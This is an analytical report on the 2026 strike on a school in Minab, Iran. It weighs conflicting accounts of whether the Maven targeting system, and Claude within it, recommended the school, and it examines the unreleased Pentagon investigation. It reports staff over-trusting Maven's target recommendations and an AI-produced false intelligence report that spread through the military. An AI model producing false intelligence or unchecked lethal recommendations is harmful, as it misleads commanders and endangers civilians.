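More time would have helped only if someone had used it for one of these checks. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists before the war. In the earlier calculation, 20 reviewers would have had 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough for a web search. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, and a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts who kept the records current. It is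 unclear whether the school was one of the late additions.

### Accounts of AI's role

The public accounts of AI's role come from different people at different stages of the investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Unnamed US officials, to Barnes and colleagues | Investigators had considered AI, but the cause was probably human error and not new technology. |
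| 11 March | People familiar with the planning, to The Washington Post | Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. A former official warned against assuming that it had picked the school. |
| 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, to Albergotti | The people who built the target lists missed the change. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. |
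| September | People involved in the internal review, to Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes | Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. |
| 23 October | David Petraeus, a retired general, in public | AI helped with targeting, but a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment. |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People failed to correct the database, as the officials said in March. Maven could then have recommended the school because the database still listed it as an IRGC site, as Bloomberg's sources said in September. But they differ on whether AI contributed at all. Albergotti concluded in March that the early suspicion of AI had been wrong, which looks premature given the September account.

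The September account deserves more weight because its sources had taken part in the review and were speaking months after the first inquiry. However, they were anonymous, and nobody has published the documents that would confirm what they said. Self-interest could also have affected both accounts, since officials who had promoted AI had a reason to blame human error and officers under investigation had a reason to blame the software.

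If the September account is right, Maven's published accuracy figures for image recognition do little to explain the failure at Minab. Maven apparently relied on a label that people had entered years before, so even a perfect image detector would have helped only if someone had used it to check the label.

Excessive trust in Maven would count as automation bias, but EconoTimes doesn't say in its summary how many staff trusted it too much, or whether they did so in this case. Officers might also have approved the same building from a paper list, as planners did with the embassy in Belgrade. To show that Maven made a difference, investigators would need to show that staff skipped a check because the recommendation came from Maven, or that the building would not have been on the first day's list without it.

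Descriptions of Claude's role in Maven also conflict. Barnes and colleagues write that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it attributes this to earlier reports and may be crediting Claude with the output of Maven as a whole. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that blames outdated data and fast, software-supported targeting rather than a language model. No public evidence shows that Claude processed the Minab entry.

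### Would more AI have prevented it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a team of analysts. A program could compare every target on a list with old and new satellite pictures and with public maps. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for a similar tool that would automatically check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review.

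Such a check could save time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of 1,000 listed targets are really schools, clinics or homes. An automatic check flags 4 of them, along with 100 correct targets that have something civilian nearby. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 104 flags would take about 21 hours, compared with 200 hours for the whole list. The check is valuable even though 96 per cent of its flags are false, because a needless review takes only 12 minutes, while a missed error can kill more than a hundred children.

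Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to a review rather than automatically remove the target. The check would also achieve nothing if commanders ignored it, as they reportedly ignored the alerts about old intelligence. AI can add false information too. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced using AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military during the same war, and the military began planning a response.

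Others argue that AI made a mistake like Minab more likely by speeding up targeting. Bloomberg's sources say Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. By 11 March, the United States had hit 5,500 targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, so mistakes will follow. As in Somalia, more strikes can also mean more deaths even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 500 is wrongly classified, a list of 200 will probably contain no errors, but a list of 1,000 will contain two on average.

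This argument is hard to apply to Minab because the building had stood in the same place for years. Analysts had from 2019 to 2026 to act on the note, so the speed of the opening attack cannot explain why they didn't. But speed may explain why nobody caught the error in the last few weeks before the strike. The best evidence for this is the reports that commanders bypassed warnings out of expediency, though commanders who wanted a large opening attack might also have hurried without AI.

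The two arguments are compatible, because a military can use AI to produce targets faster without using it to check them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Software that could compare satellite images apparently already existed at the time of the Minab strike. Running it on every fixed target before a strike, instead of waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious, would have required a change in procedure more than an advance in AI.

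### The unpublished investigation

By 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report to the command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections to release them. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

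The military also left out part of its standard review. After a strike, analysts assess whether the weapon hit its target, then how much damage it did, and finally what all the available intelligence shows about the result. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages within a week, but that commanders had not ordered the third by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Other sources said both could have happened at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the war continued.

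Investigators could fairly easily answer several questions about AI's role from records the Pentagon probably holds. Maven's logs might show when the school entered the list, which database entry the recommendation used, and how long each reviewer kept the file open. Other records should show who saw the alert about old data, whether anyone requested vetting, and who approved the target. Investigators could also look for other entries with the same fault. The public does not know how many other targets on the first day's list had equally old records, or whether anyone has checked the entries still in use.
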